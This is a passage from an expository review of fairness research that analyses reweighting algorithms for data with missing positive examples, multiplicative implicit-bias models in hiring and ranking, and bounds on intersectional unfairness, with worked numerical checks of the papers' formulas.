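4. Give every record a weight, and choose the classifier with the lowest weighted error on the biased data.

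Negative examples have a weight of 1 because none are missing. If G is the set of groups a person belongs to, a positive example from that person has the weight

w = β₀^(|G|−1) / ∏ βᵢ,

where the product runs over the groups in G. This is one divided by the survival probability from Lemma 2.3. The weighted error is the total weight of the records that the classifier gets wrong, divided by the total weight of all records.

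In the earlier example, two groups each halve a positive example's chance of survival. Of the 400 positives that belong to both groups, 100 survive, and each has a weight of 4. A classifier that rejects all 100 makes 100 visible errors, but the algorithm counts them as 400.

The unbiased sample is used only to estimate the retention rates, and the classifier trains on the biased data alone. Diana and Tolbert point out that an auditor can reuse the rates on later batches of biased data. This works only while the process that removes the records stays the same.

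### How much data the guarantee requires

Theorem 3.1 states how many records are enough for the weighted error to be within ε of the classifier's true error, with probability at least 1 − δ. Let k be the number of groups, β_min the lowest retention rate of any group and |H| the size of the set of classifiers from which the algorithm chooses. The requirements depend on the quantity

B = β₀^(k−2) × β_min^(1−k) − 1.

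The theorem asks for

- 121B⁴/(2ε²) × ln(4|H|(k+1)/δ) biased records in total,
- 363B²/(pᵢε²) × ln(4(k+1)/δ) unbiased records from each group i, and
- the same number of biased records from each group, with the group's positive rate in the biased data in place of pᵢ.

B is large when some records have large weights. A few of these records can then dominate the weighted error, so the auditor needs more data to average out the random variation they cause. The table shows the first two requirements, without their logarithms, for β₀ = 0.8, β_min = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and groups in which half the members are positive.

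| Groups (k) | Retention rates to estimate | Biased records | Unbiased records per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6,050 | 73,000 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 3.8 × 10⁶ |
| 10 | 11 | 3 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10⁸ |

The number of parameters grows linearly with the number of groups, but the sufficient sample size grows exponentially. Each additional group multiplies the largest weight by β₀/β_min, which is 1.6 here, and eventually multiplies the bound on biased records by the fourth power of that ratio, about 6.6. With a million classifiers to choose from and δ = 0.05, the logarithms multiply the bound by another factor of about 20 for biased records and about 6 for unbiased ones.

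These figures are theoretical upper bounds on the data needed. They are high enough to cover unfavourable cases in which the most heavily weighted records matter a great deal, but in practice few people belong to all ten groups. A rough calculation of the sampling error gives a more useful estimate. If half of a group is positive and the biased dataset is much larger than the unbiased one, 1,000 unbiased records from the group are enough to estimate its retention rate to within about 12%.

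The theorem also gives no reason to think that reweighting saves unbiased data in ordinary problems, although an early version of the paper described the main result as needing much less of it than learning from unbiased data alone. With five groups, the theorem requires about 23 million unbiased records from each group. A standard bound for ordinary learning, with the same ε and δ and a million classifiers, requires about 900 unbiased records and no biased ones. The theorem's requirement for unbiased data does not depend on |H|, so it is lower than the standard one only when the set of classifiers is extremely large. Both figures are upper bounds, so the comparison does not prove that reweighting needs more unbiased data.

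There are also mistakes in the theorem's statement:

- **It requires no data when there is no bias.** If every retention rate is 1, B is 0 and so are all the sample sizes. Nobody can estimate a classifier's error from no records.
- **It uses too small a maximum weight.** Someone in all k groups can have a weight of β₀^(k−1)/β_min^k, but B uses the weight of someone in k − 1 groups. Correcting this raises the figure for five groups from 1.6 × 10⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁸.
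- **It misdefines |H|.** Diana and Tolbert define |H| as the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. Their proof adds up the probability of failure over all classifiers, so |H| has to be the number of classifiers. For an infinite set, such as all logistic regressions, standard theory replaces ln |H| with a term roughly proportional to the VC dimension.

Diana and Tolbert deduce from Theorem 3.1 that the algorithm's chosen classifier is nearly as accurate as the best one in the set. This property is called *agnostic PAC learnability*, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and "agnostic" means that the set need not contain a perfect classifier. The deduction depends on the weights being right, but it is sound in outline, since the classifier with the lowest estimated error must have close to the lowest true error when the estimates are good.

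### Three checks by arithmetic

Small examples are enough to test the formulas. The problems below are all in the June 2024 version of the paper. Tolbert lists the paper as forthcoming in the *American Philosophical Quarterly*, and the journal version may correct these problems.

Lemma 2.1 can give positive rates above 100%, such as the 128% in the earlier example of two groups. With more groups, this can happen even when each group's rate is much closer to the overall rate. If the overall positive rate is 50% and eight groups each have a rate of 55%, the lemma gives 0.5 × 1.1⁸, or 107%, for people in all eight.

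The algorithm doesn't use Lemma 2.1 to compute weights, so an impossible positive rate does not by itself make the weights wrong. But the formula for retention rates in Lemma 2.3 can also give impossible values. If half of all positives survive, but 80% of the positives in each of two groups do, it gives a survival probability of 128% for the overlap. Each surviving record there would have a weight of 0.78, which must be wrong because when records only go missing, each survivor should count for at least one person. An auditor can check for weights below 1 before training anything.

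The algorithm uses Lemma 2.3 to weight people who belong to *exactly* the groups in a set, but the lemma describes everyone who belongs to *at least* those groups. Diana and Tolbert remark that for someone in only one group the formula reduces to βᵢ, "as desired", but βᵢ is an average over all members of the group, including those who also belong to other groups.

In the example with two halved groups, surviving positives who are only in group A should have a weight of 2, but the formula gives 1/0.375 = 2.67. Positives in neither group should have a weight of 1, but the formula gives 1/0.5625 = 1.78. The formula gives the correct weight, 4, only for people in both groups.

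The algorithm estimates the overall retention rate, β₀, incorrectly. It uses Lemma 2.2 for each group, but for β₀ it divides the positive rate in the biased data by the positive rate in the unbiased sample. Suppose half of everyone is positive, and half of the positives and all of the negatives are retained. One third of the remaining records are positive, so the algorithm estimates β₀ as (1/3)/(1/2) = 0.67 instead of 0.5. The 2023 version made the same mistake for groups. The estimate is too high whenever positives are missing, and more data does not help, because the accuracy proof assumes that this ratio equals β₀.

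The second and third errors have opposite effects. Applying the lemma to exact combinations gives too much weight to people in few groups, while overestimating β₀ gives too much weight to people in several. In the two-group example, the algorithm estimates β₀ as 0.36/0.5 = 0.72. The table shows how both errors affect the training data, in which each row should end up with 400 positives.

| People | Surviving positives | Correct weight | Weight using the true β₀ | Weight using the algorithm's β₀ | Positives after the algorithm's reweighting |
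|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In neither group | 400 | 1 | 1.78 | 1.39 | 556 |
| In A only | 200 | 2 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 533 |
| In B only | 200 | 2 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 533 |
| In both groups | 100 | 4 | 4 | 5.12 | 512 |

The algorithm overcounts positives in every subgroup, but the four rows are nearly equal, so most of the difference between subgroups is gone. The positives have a total weight of 2,134, and the negatives 1,600. A classifier that rejects everyone therefore has a weighted error of 57%, although its true error is 50%, and collecting more records doesn't remove this gap. All three independence assumptions hold in this example, but the theorem's conclusion is false for a small ε such as 0.05.

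The errors do not always cancel this well. Suppose there are ten groups, each containing a tenth of the population and each halving the survival rate, and half the population is positive. A surviving positive from someone in exactly three of the groups should have a weight of 8, but the algorithm gives it 17.9. For someone in none of the groups, it gives 1.34 instead of 1.

Both mistakes are easy to fix. Applying Lemma 2.2 to the whole population gives the correct β₀. For the exact combinations, the auditor also estimates a retention rate for the people outside each group, as in the earlier example. The correct weight is β₀^(k−1) divided by the product of k rates, one for each group. Each rate is the members' rate if the person belongs to that group and the non-members' rate otherwise. This requires 2k + 1 rates instead of k + 1, still far fewer than 2^k.

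### Experiments on three datasets

Diana and Tolbert tested the algorithm on three datasets that researchers often use to study fairness. Adult contains American census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the task is to predict reoffending. ACS Employment comes from a more recent American census survey, and the task is to predict whether a person has a job. They based the groups on race and sex, with five in Adult and seven in ACS Employment.

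None of these datasets comes with a record of what is missing, so Diana and Tolbert created the bias themselves. They set aside 20% of each dataset for testing. For the reweighting method, they took a further 20% of the training data, or 16% of the whole dataset, as the unbiased sample. They then drew a random retention rate for each group and deleted positive examples from the training data accordingly. They repeated the procedure with 100 random seeds and trained a logistic regression in five ways:

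| Model | Training data |
|---|---|
| Unbiased | Unfiltered records, cut to the size of the biased dataset |
| Biased | Filtered records, with no correction |
| Reweighted | Filtered records, with the algorithm's weights |
| SMOTE | Filtered records, with synthetic positives added to make the groups equal in size |
| Under-sampling | Filtered records, with positives removed to make the groups equal in size |

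SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique) creates each artificial record by blending a real one with similar records. Neither resampling method used the unbiased sample, so neither could distinguish a group that had lost positives from one that was small to begin with. Diana and Tolbert call this a "very naive" baseline, which they included because someone without their method might well try it.

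On Adult, the reweighted model's accuracy closely matched the unbiased model's. The biased model had a lower median accuracy and varied more between seeds, and both resampling methods did worse than reweighting. On ACS Employment, the reweighted model had about the same median accuracy as the unbiased model, while the biased model was much less accurate. SMOTE recovered part of the lost accuracy, and under-sampling did worst of all. The biased model's accuracy varied especially widely on this dataset, which Diana and Tolbert suggest may be because filtering more groups introduces more uncertainty. On COMPAS, the reweighted model was competitive with the unbiased model, though its median accuracy was slightly lower and its results varied more.

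On Adult and ACS Employment, the reweighted model was also about as accurate as the unbiased one for every individual group, including small ones such as Pacific Islanders and Alaska Natives. Diana and Tolbert compared accuracy for whole groups, such as Black people and women, but not for subgroups such as Black women, where the overlap formula matters most.

### Why flawed weights can still give good accuracy

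A logistic regression normally accepts people whose estimated probability of being positive is above 50%. In the two-group example, the training data count positives 1.33 times too heavily for people in A only, so a well-fitted model accepts anyone among them whose true probability is above 43%. It makes the wrong decision only for those between 43% and 50%, and these close calls reduce accuracy only slightly. Even imperfect weights therefore remove most of the error. Without any correction, the odds for someone in both groups are a quarter of what they should be, so the model rejects everyone in both groups whose true probability is below 80%.

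Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the estimated retention rates are right. A simulation makes it possible to test the estimates directly against the rates that generated the missing data, but Diana and Tolbert evaluated only the classifiers. An auditor who wants to report how severely a process disadvantages each group, rather than train a better classifier, needs accurate rates.

The experiments also lack a comparison with the obvious alternative of training only on the small unbiased sample, so they can't show how much the biased data contributed. The unbiased model in the experiments was trained on as many records as the biased dataset contains, so it shows the best one could hope for, not what an auditor could do with the small sample. A logistic regression has few parameters and may need only a few thousand records to come close to its best accuracy.

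### What the independence tests can and cannot show

Diana and Tolbert checked the independence assumptions by computing the correlation between each pair of groups and by running chi-squared tests, which compare the number of people in an overlap with the number expected under independence. They did both for everyone and for positive examples alone. Many of the correlations were weak and changed little among the positives. The chi-squared results were more mixed. COMPAS had the highest proportion of pairs with significant dependence. On all three datasets, slightly fewer pairs were significant among the positives, but there were also fewer records to test.

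COMPAS was also the dataset where reweighting fell furthest short of unbiased training, as one would expect if dependence harms the method. But three datasets are too few to show that it does, since they differ in many other ways. Diana and Tolbert conclude that the method performed well even where independence did not hold.

A chi-squared test checks whether dependence is detectable, not whether it is large enough to matter. At the usual 5% level, a correlation of 0.01 is statistically significant with 40,000 records, though it would barely affect the weights, while a correlation of 0.06 is not significant with 1,000 records.

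Weakly correlated groups can still be dependent. Where a dataset records one race per person, nobody can belong to two racial groups. Suppose one racial group contains 10% of 40,000 people and another contains 3%. If membership were independent, 120 people would belong to both, but none do. The correlation between the two groups is only −0.06 because both are small. This dependence does little harm, since the algorithm never has to compute a weight for an empty overlap. But it means that a person in such data can belong to at most two groups, one racial group and women. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about people in three or more groups, for whom the weights are largest and the errors in them compound.

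Three or more groups can pass the independence test for every pair and still be dependent. Suppose A and B are independent and each contain half the population, and C consists of everyone who belongs to exactly one of them. C also contains half the population, and each pair of groups shares a quarter of the population, so all three pairs pass the test. If the three groups were independent, an eighth of the population would belong to all of them, but nobody does, because C excludes anyone in both A and B. Detecting this dependence requires counting the people in all three groups or measuring dependence among all the groups together, for example with total correlation.

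### What simulated filtering leaves untested

Diana and Tolbert created the biased data by deleting positives, which made several of the model's assumptions true. Their filter removed no negatives, changed no labels, and deleted positives from each group at that group's own rate, with no extra loss for particular combinations of groups. The unbiased sample came from the same population as the biased data because both were parts of one dataset. A real employer, however, may reject qualified disabled women for reasons that do not apply to disabled men or to other women, and its only unbiased records may come from a different decade. The experiments measure how well the algorithm reverses a process like the one it assumes, but they don't show how often real processes work that way.

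"Unbiased" in these experiments also means only "before filtering". The COMPAS data record whether the authorities charged a defendant again, which depends on policing as well as the defendant's behaviour. If police are more likely to catch members of one group, the original labels and the test data already contain that bias. A method that perfectly restored the deleted records would reproduce that bias and still score well.

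## Multiplied bias in hiring and ranking

A hiring committee can read every application and still underrate some candidates. In models of this bias, each group also has a β, but it is the share of a candidate's true value that the evaluator perceives, not a retention rate. With a β of 0.8, the evaluator sees a candidate worth 100 as worth 80.

### One group and one β

In *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) consider a committee that chooses a few finalists from a large pool. Each candidate has a true value, such as the revenue an executive would bring in. The committee judges majority candidates correctly but divides the value of every minority candidate by a constant above 1. Later authors multiply by a β between 0 and 1 instead, so dividing by 2 becomes multiplying by a β of 0.5.

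Both groups' true values come from the same power law, in which the share of candidates worth at least t is t^−(1+δ). A small δ means a few candidates are worth far more than the rest.

Kleinberg and Raghavan built the model to study the Rooney Rule, which the National Football League adopted in 2002 and which requires teams to interview at least one minority candidate for a head coaching job. The rule can correct a biased choice, but it can also replace a stronger candidate with a weaker one. They derive exactly when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. With two finalists, δ = 1 and equally many applicants from each group, this happens when β is below about 0.54. With half as many minority applicants as majority applicants, β must be below about 0.35.

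They also show how to estimate β from past hires. If true value follows a power law with tail exponent 1+δ, multiplying a group's perceived value by β changes who comes top in the same way as multiplying the group's size by β^(1+δ). Suppose the two groups supply equal numbers of applicants and 20 of 100 hires come from the minority. The ratio of minority to majority hires is 1 to 4, so β^(1+δ) is 1/4. That makes β 0.5 if δ is 1, but 0.71 if δ is 3, so the auditor has to know how true value is distributed.

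Even when δ is known, estimating β requires assuming that both groups have the same distribution. If minority candidates were all worth 20% less and the committee were unbiased, its record would look the same as that of a committee with a β of 0.8. Blum and Stangl needed equal base rates for the same reason. Kleinberg and Raghavan defend their version of the assumption by saying that in many settings, true differences between groups appear small compared with the effects of bias.

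### One β for each overlapping group

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020), in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, extend the model to people in several groups. The perceived value is the true value times the β of every group the person belongs to:

perceived value = true value × ∏ βᵢ.

Suppose β is 0.8 for women and 0.75 for disabled people. The evaluator sees a disabled woman worth 100 as worth 100 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 60, and ranks her below a non-disabled man worth 61.

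This has the same structure as Diana and Tolbert's abandoned first model, with perceived value in place of the chance of survival. Like that model, it requires separate effects but not independent membership, so disability must reduce perceived value by the same fraction for women as for men.

Celis and colleagues multiply biases because they think it natural to expect more bias against people in several groups. Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022), in *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, cite the sociologist Deborah King's 1988 theory of "multiple jeopardy", which holds that such biases compound. They also cite Wennerås and Wold's study of applications for Swedish research fellowships. Reviewers scored women below equally productive men, and they scored women with no connection to the committee below both connected women and unconnected men.

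This evidence suggests that people in the overlap do worst, but it doesn't favour multiplication over other rules that would also put them last. Multiplication is milder here than addition, leaving the disabled woman at 60 instead of 55, so the model fits poorly with Crenshaw's view of combined harm.

### What hiring experiments found

Researchers test for hiring bias by sending employers fictitious applications that differ only in details such as the applicant's name. If every β is below 1, applicants in the overlap should get the fewest callbacks. This prediction holds for any distribution of true value.

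The size of the gap depends on the distribution of true values. Suppose they are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and employers call everyone they rate above 50. With the two βs above, employers call 50% of non-disabled men, 37.5% of non-disabled women, 33.3% of disabled men and 16.7% of disabled women. Multiplying the callback ratios would give 25% for disabled women. Callback rates that don't multiply are therefore weak evidence against the model, but the evidence against it is strong if people in both groups are called back at least as often as people in only one.

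*Racism in Europe* explains *double jeopardy*, the view that belonging to a second disadvantaged group makes things worse. *Career Barriers of Chinese Self-Expatriate Women* describes a rival view, *ethnic prominence*, which holds that ethnicity overshadows gender and that minority women do no worse than minority men. In two field experiments with recruiters, *Double Jeopardy Upon Resume Screening* found that Arab women received better ratings than Arab men.

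*Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) combined 37 American experiments covering 243,202 applications. Among Black applicants, men received about 1% more callbacks than women, with a 95% interval from 10% fewer to 13% more. Among white applicants, men received about 3% fewer callbacks than women. Neither difference was statistically significant. On average, β for women was close to 1 in both races, so there was little gender penalty to compound.

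*Missing Results of Discrimination* (Gaddis, Quadlin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 experiments and found that landlords discriminated against Black men, favoured white women and treated Black women about the same as white men. Multiplying a penalty for being Black by a bonus for being a woman would produce this pattern, so the model could fit these results with only a small change, allowing β to exceed 1. In Sweden, Bjørnshagen, Rooth and Ugreninov sent 2,048 applications and found that non-disabled applicants received 33% more callbacks than wheelchair users. The disadvantage was similar for men and women on average, as separate effects would predict.

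Other results contradict the assumption that each attribute has a separate effect. Di Stasio and Larsen (2020), in *The Racialized and Gendered Workplace*, found that employers in five European countries preferred white women to white men for female-typed jobs, but gave women of colour no advantage over men of the same race. Black and Middle Eastern men faced the most racial discrimination in male-typed jobs. A single β for women cannot describe an advantage that only white women receive. Park and Oh report a similar pattern in the United States, though their estimates for Black applicants are too imprecise to establish that the two races differ. Lahey and Oxley, in *Discrimination at the Intersection of Age, Race, and Gender*, found that the penalty for Black applicants shrank in middle age and returned for older applicants, so the factor for race depended on age.

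In the largest test of many characteristics at once, the penalties came closer to adding than to multiplying. Qvist and Larsen (2023), in *Labour market discrimination*, asked 5,017 Danish employers each to rate four invented applicants from 0 to 10 on how likely they were to hire them. The applicants varied in gender, age, religious background, employment and preferred working hours. Adding the average penalties gives a rating of 6.95 for the most advantaged profile, an employed 45-year-old Christian man seeking full-time work. It gives 1.11 for a 75-year-old Muslim woman who has been out of work for 18 months and wants shorter hours. Converting the same penalties into factors and multiplying them would give her roughly 1.7.

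When Qvist and Larsen allowed all the characteristics to interact, the predicted scores rose slightly, so the combined penalties were a little smaller than the sum of the separate ones. For example, being unemployed lowered older applicants' scores by fewer points than younger applicants' scores. They call this a "multiplicative weakening effect", but a fixed β would produce the same pattern, because a quarter of a low score is fewer points than a quarter of a high one. Ratings that cannot fall below 0 would also produce it. The only sign of a stronger combined penalty was that employers chose 70-year-old Muslim women less often than comparable men, and this gap did not appear at other ages or in the ratings.

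β also differs between evaluators. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies. Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The average gender gap was insignificant, yet its standard deviation was 2.7 points, so an average near zero can hide companies that favour men and others that favour women. Among language models that screen résumés, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that OpenAI's 2023 model favoured white candidates by 2.12 points, its 2024 model favoured Black candidates by 0.61 points, and its 2026 model showed no gap. An estimate of β for one evaluator may be useless for the next.

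### Setting minimum numbers instead of estimating β

An employer who knew β could divide it out of every score. Celis and colleagues point out that an accurate estimate may not exist, and that an openly prejudiced interviewer could defeat any correction by giving one group arbitrarily low scores. They instead propose requiring a minimum number of candidates from each disadvantaged group.

This works because β lowers the scores of everyone in a subgroup by the same factor. The evaluator still ranks the members of that subgroup correctly, and errs only when comparing them with people outside it. An employer who knows how many people to take from each subgroup can therefore leave the choice of individuals to the biased evaluator.

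The right number is easy to find if all groups have the same distribution of true value. If there are two groups that do not overlap and one makes up a quarter of the pool, it will on average supply a quarter of the best candidates. Celis and colleagues prove that if true values are uniformly distributed, requiring this share at every point down the ranking recovers nearly all the lost value in large selections, whatever β is.

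They tested the method on scores from the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, which about 98,000 women and 287,000 men took. In each of 5,000 trials, they drew 1,000 candidates from distributions fitted to the scores, multiplied the women's scores by a β of 1/4, 1/2 or 1, and ranked the top 100. A suitable minimum brought the total true value close to the best possible, and a wide range of minimums did better than none. Simulations with citation counts gave similar results. Both tests divided people only into men and women, so neither covered overlapping groups or the product of several βs.

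In a further simulation, where the distributions differed, Celis and colleagues assumed that the exam understated women's ability and rescaled women's scores to have the same average as men's. Women's rescaled scores were less spread out than men's, so fewer women were at the very top. Without a minimum share for women, they would get about 10% of the 10,000 places. Minimums from 11% to 19.4% raised the average true value of those admitted, and 15% raised it most. The proportional minimum, about 25%, would have lowered it.

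### Why minimums for single groups fall short

When groups overlap, a committee can meet the minimum for every group and still choose the wrong mix of subgroups. Suppose it has met its minimums for women and for disabled people. It can replace a non-disabled woman and a disabled man with a disabled woman and a non-disabled man without changing the number of women or disabled people. If all four are worth 100, but the committee values them at 80, 75, 60 and 100 respectively, it thinks the swap raises the total from 155 to 160. It will keep making such swaps even when the people it adds are slightly worse than those it drops.

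In general, the perceived gain from a swap between equally good candidates is their true value times

1 − β₁ − β₂ + β₁β₂ = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂).

This is the additive interaction between the two biases, and it is positive whenever both groups face bias. Mehrotra and colleagues use it to prove that no choice of minimums for single groups recovers all the value. Their Theorem 3.1 makes these assumptions:

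- True values are independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.
- The committee selects between a fraction η and a fraction 1 − η of the pool.
- Each of the four subgroups contains more than a fraction ρ of the pool.
- Both βs are below 1, and the pool is large enough.

The expected share of the best possible total value that the committee obtains is then at most

1 − [(ρ/3) × min(η, 1 − η) × (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)]².

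Mehrotra and colleagues extend the result to other distributions, such as truncated normal ones, and to cases where the bias against people in both groups is stronger or weaker than the product of the two βs. Their paper has no experiments on data. It plots the best result that minimums for single groups can achieve when the four subgroups are equally large and the committee selects half the pool. In that case, the loss approaches one ninth as both βs approach 0.

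These figures are for the same case with less extreme biases and a very large pool. Each is a percentage of the best possible total value.

| β for the two groups | Loss with no minimums | Loss with the best single-group minimums | Loss guaranteed by Theorem 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.75 | 1.1% | 0.008% | 0.0004% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 7.8% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 15% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
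| Both near 0 | 16.7% | 11.1% | 0.2% |

When bias is moderate, minimums for single groups recover almost everything lost to it, so adding minimums for overlaps helps very little. Overlap minimums help a lot only when evaluators see candidates at a small fraction of their worth. People in exactly one group can also lose out to those in the overlap. With βs of 0.8 and 0.75 and proportional minimums for each group, the committee selects 49.2% of people in exactly one group and 50.8% of those in both or neither. These figures are for two groups and uniformly distributed values, and Mehrotra and colleagues leave open whether the loss can be greater with more groups or other distributions.

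If bias subtracts a fixed number of points for each group, the swap brings no perceived gain, and Mehrotra and colleagues prove that proportional minimums for single groups are then enough. This result holds when the additive interaction is zero for candidates at the cutoff. The penalties in the Danish experiment were nearly additive, which suggests that employers there would gain little from minimums for overlaps between groups.

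### Minimums for every overlap

Theorem 3.2 of Mehrotra and colleagues shows that minimums for every subgroup can bring the loss below any chosen fraction ε, provided the pool is large enough and the committee selects at least a fixed share of it. The theorem holds for any number of groups, any βs and any continuous distribution of non-negative values, as long as each person's value is drawn independently from that distribution. It also doesn't require each group to have a separate effect, so it still holds when a bias affects only disabled women, as long as the committee ranks disabled women correctly among themselves.

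If the committee selects n people from a pool of m, and there are p groups, the minimum for a subgroup with s members is

(s/m) × n × (1 − ε) + nε/2^p,

or s if that is smaller. Take 1,000 applicants for 100 places, of whom 600 are in neither group, 200 only in A, 150 only in B and 50 in both. With ε = 0.1, the minimums are 56.5, 20.5, 16 and 7. They add up to 100, so apart from rounding they fix the whole composition of the selection, including the number of people from neither group.

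An employer can set these minimums without estimating bias, but must know each applicant's subgroup. Mehrotra and colleagues note that official statistics mostly report race and gender separately, so even the expected sizes of the overlaps may be unknown. The employer must also know whether true value has the same distribution in every subgroup. Past hiring decisions cannot show this, because they reflect the evaluator's bias as well as the candidates' true value. Finding out would require a measure of performance free of that bias, including for people the employer would normally reject.

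Small subgroups also cause problems for proportional minimums. Suppose ten attributes divide 10,240 applicants into 1,024 subgroups of ten people each, and the employer selects a tenth of the applicants. A proportional minimum reserves one place for the best person in each subgroup. If applicants' values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the people selected this way have an average value of 0.91, while the best tenth of the whole pool averages 0.95. The minimums would reduce the total value by about 4% even if the employer had no bias.

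## Estimating the worst subgroup from single attributes

An auditor with reliable figures for each attribute may still want to know how far apart the best- and worst-treated subgroups are. Molina and Loiseau give an exact formula for calculating this gap from the single-attribute figures, but it requires two kinds of independence. For other cases they offer a bound, which is usually too loose to use, and an approximation, which did reasonably well on census data.

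### Measuring the largest gap

Molina and Loiseau compare how often two subgroups receive the same prediction. For a prediction y and subgroups a and a′, the gap is

u(y, a, a′) = |log( P(y | a) / P(y | a′) )|,

where the logarithm is natural. *Intersectional unfairness*, written u\*, is the largest gap over all predictions and all pairs of subgroups. Suppose an employer selects 40% of one subgroup and 10% of another. The selection rates have a ratio of 4, whose logarithm is 1.39. The rejection rates, 60% and 90%, have a ratio of only 1.5, so selection determines the gap between these two subgroups. Setting a limit on u\* is the same as requiring *differential fairness*, which *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* describes as a limit on this log ratio for every pair.

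The single-attribute version, uₖ\*, is the largest gap in rates between two values of attribute k, such as men and women. It cannot exceed u\*, because each group's rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates. Equal treatment of every subgroup therefore guarantees equal treatment on every attribute, as *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) points out. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) notes that the reverse does not hold. Single-attribute audits give a lower bound on u\*, but an upper bound requires further information.

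### When single-attribute ratios multiply

Proposition 3.1 of Molina and Loiseau gives u\* exactly if the attributes are independent in the whole population and also independent among people who receive the same prediction. The derivation of Diana and Tolbert's Lemma 2.1 also works here, with predictions in place of true labels, and gives

P(y | a) = P(y) × ∏ P(y | aₖ) / P(y).

The subgroup with the highest rate combines the highest-rate value of each attribute, and the subgroup with the lowest rate combines the lowest-rate values. When we divide one by the other, the P(y) terms cancel:

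highest P(y | a) / lowest P(y | a) = ∏ (highest P(y | aₖ) / lowest P(y | aₖ)).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and u\* is the largest value of this sum over the possible predictions. u\* can be smaller than the sum of the uₖ\*, because one attribute's largest ratio may be for selection and another's for rejection.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job:

| Applicants | Number | Selected | Selection rate |
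|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60, not disabled | 250 | 150 | 60% |
| Over 60, not disabled | 250 | 120 | 48% |
| Under 60, disabled | 250 | 100 | 40% |
| Over 60, disabled | 250 | 80 | 32% |

The employer selects 50% of applicants under 60 and 40% of those over 60, a ratio of 1.25. It selects 54% of non-disabled applicants and 36% of disabled ones, a ratio of 1.5. The product, 1.875, equals the ratio between the selection rates for non-disabled applicants under 60 (60%) and disabled applicants over 60 (32%). In natural logarithms, 0.22 + 0.41 = 0.63. An auditor who reported only the larger single-attribute ratio would understate the gap between these two subgroups.

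The formula implies that the best- and worst-treated subgroups differ on every attribute that affects the prediction. *MIFair* (2026) found something similar in the Adult census data, where the most biased pairs of subgroups were those with no attribute value in common.

### A hidden restriction for yes-or-no decisions

Molina and Loiseau say their conditions are "almost never randomly satisfied". The conditions are even stricter for a yes-or-no decision, because they can hold only if at most one attribute is associated with it.

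As with Lemma 2.1, combining positives and negatives can create a correlation. If age and disability are independent among the selected applicants and among the rejected ones, their covariance in the whole pool is

P(selected) × P(rejected) × d₁ × d₂,

where d₁ is the difference between the share of selected and rejected applicants who are over 60, and d₂ is the same difference for disability. If the attributes are also independent in the whole pool, this product must be zero, so d₁ or d₂ is zero. Proposition 3.1 can combine two real biases only when there are at least three possible predictions, such as "hire", "interview" and "reject".

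The example above avoids this restriction because it uses the formula only for selection, which requires independence among all applicants and among the selected ones, but not among the rejected. Independence among the 550 rejected applicants would put about 175 in the overlap, but there are 170. Molina and Loiseau give a version for a single outcome in their appendix, which is more useful for an auditor who cares mainly about who gets the job.

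### Why independent attributes are not enough

A counterexample in Molina and Loiseau's appendix shows what happens when attributes are independent in the population but not among people with the same prediction. The probabilities in the paper correspond to these numbers for 1,600 people and two groups, A and B:

| People | Number | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In neither group | 400 | 100 | 25% |
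| In A only | 400 | 300 | 75% |
| In B only | 400 | 300 | 75% |
| In both groups | 400 | 100 | 25% |

Membership in A is independent of membership in B, and every single-attribute selection rate is 50%, so the formula gives a gap of zero. But people in exactly one group are three times as likely to be selected as everyone else, so u\* is log 3, or 1.10. This is a milder form of the fairness gerrymandering that Kearns and colleagues described.

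Membership in A and in B is dependent among the 800 selected people. Half of them belong to A and half to B, so 200 would belong to both if the memberships were independent, but only 100 do.

### Total correlation

Since the exact conditions rarely hold, Molina and Loiseau measure how far the data depart from them. They begin with *total correlation*, which compares how common each subgroup is with how common it would be if the attributes were independent. For a person in subgroup a, define

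L = log( P(a) / ∏ P(aₖ) ).

L is positive if the person's subgroup is more common than independence implies, and negative if it is rarer. Total correlation is the average of L over the population. It is zero if the attributes are independent and positive otherwise.

In the earlier pool where age and disability went together, 80% of applicants were in subgroups 1.6 times as common as independence implies, and 20% were in subgroups only 0.4 times as common. The total correlation is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4 = 0.19. Unlike tests on pairs, total correlation detects dependence among three or more groups. In the earlier example, a third group consisted of everyone in exactly one of the other two. Each combination that occurred was twice as common as independence implies, so the total correlation is log 2, or 0.69.

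The bound depends on how much L varies between people. Let σ be the standard deviation of L, and let σᵧ be the standard deviation of the same quantity calculated among people with the same prediction. Molina and Loiseau combine the two into

s\* = (σ^(2/3) + σᵧ^(2/3))^(3/2).

They state that s\* is zero only when both kinds of independence hold. This is true if every combination of attributes occurs. In the three-group example, however, L is log 2 for everybody, so σ is zero even though the groups are dependent. The bound still holds in such cases because a constant L cancels when we divide one subgroup's rate by another's.

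### A bound on most comparisons

Molina and Loiseau bound the gap in most comparisons between people, rather than u\* itself. Each comparison starts with a prediction drawn at random, in proportion to how often the classifier makes it. Two people are then drawn at random from those who received it, and the gap is calculated between their subgroups for that prediction. A classifier is *(ε, δ)-probably intersectionally fair* if at most a fraction δ of these comparisons have a gap above ε. When δ is zero, the smallest possible ε is u\*.

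Theorem 3.2 states that every classifier meets this definition with

ε₁ = 2√2 × s\*/√δ + the largest sum of single-attribute log ratios for any one prediction.

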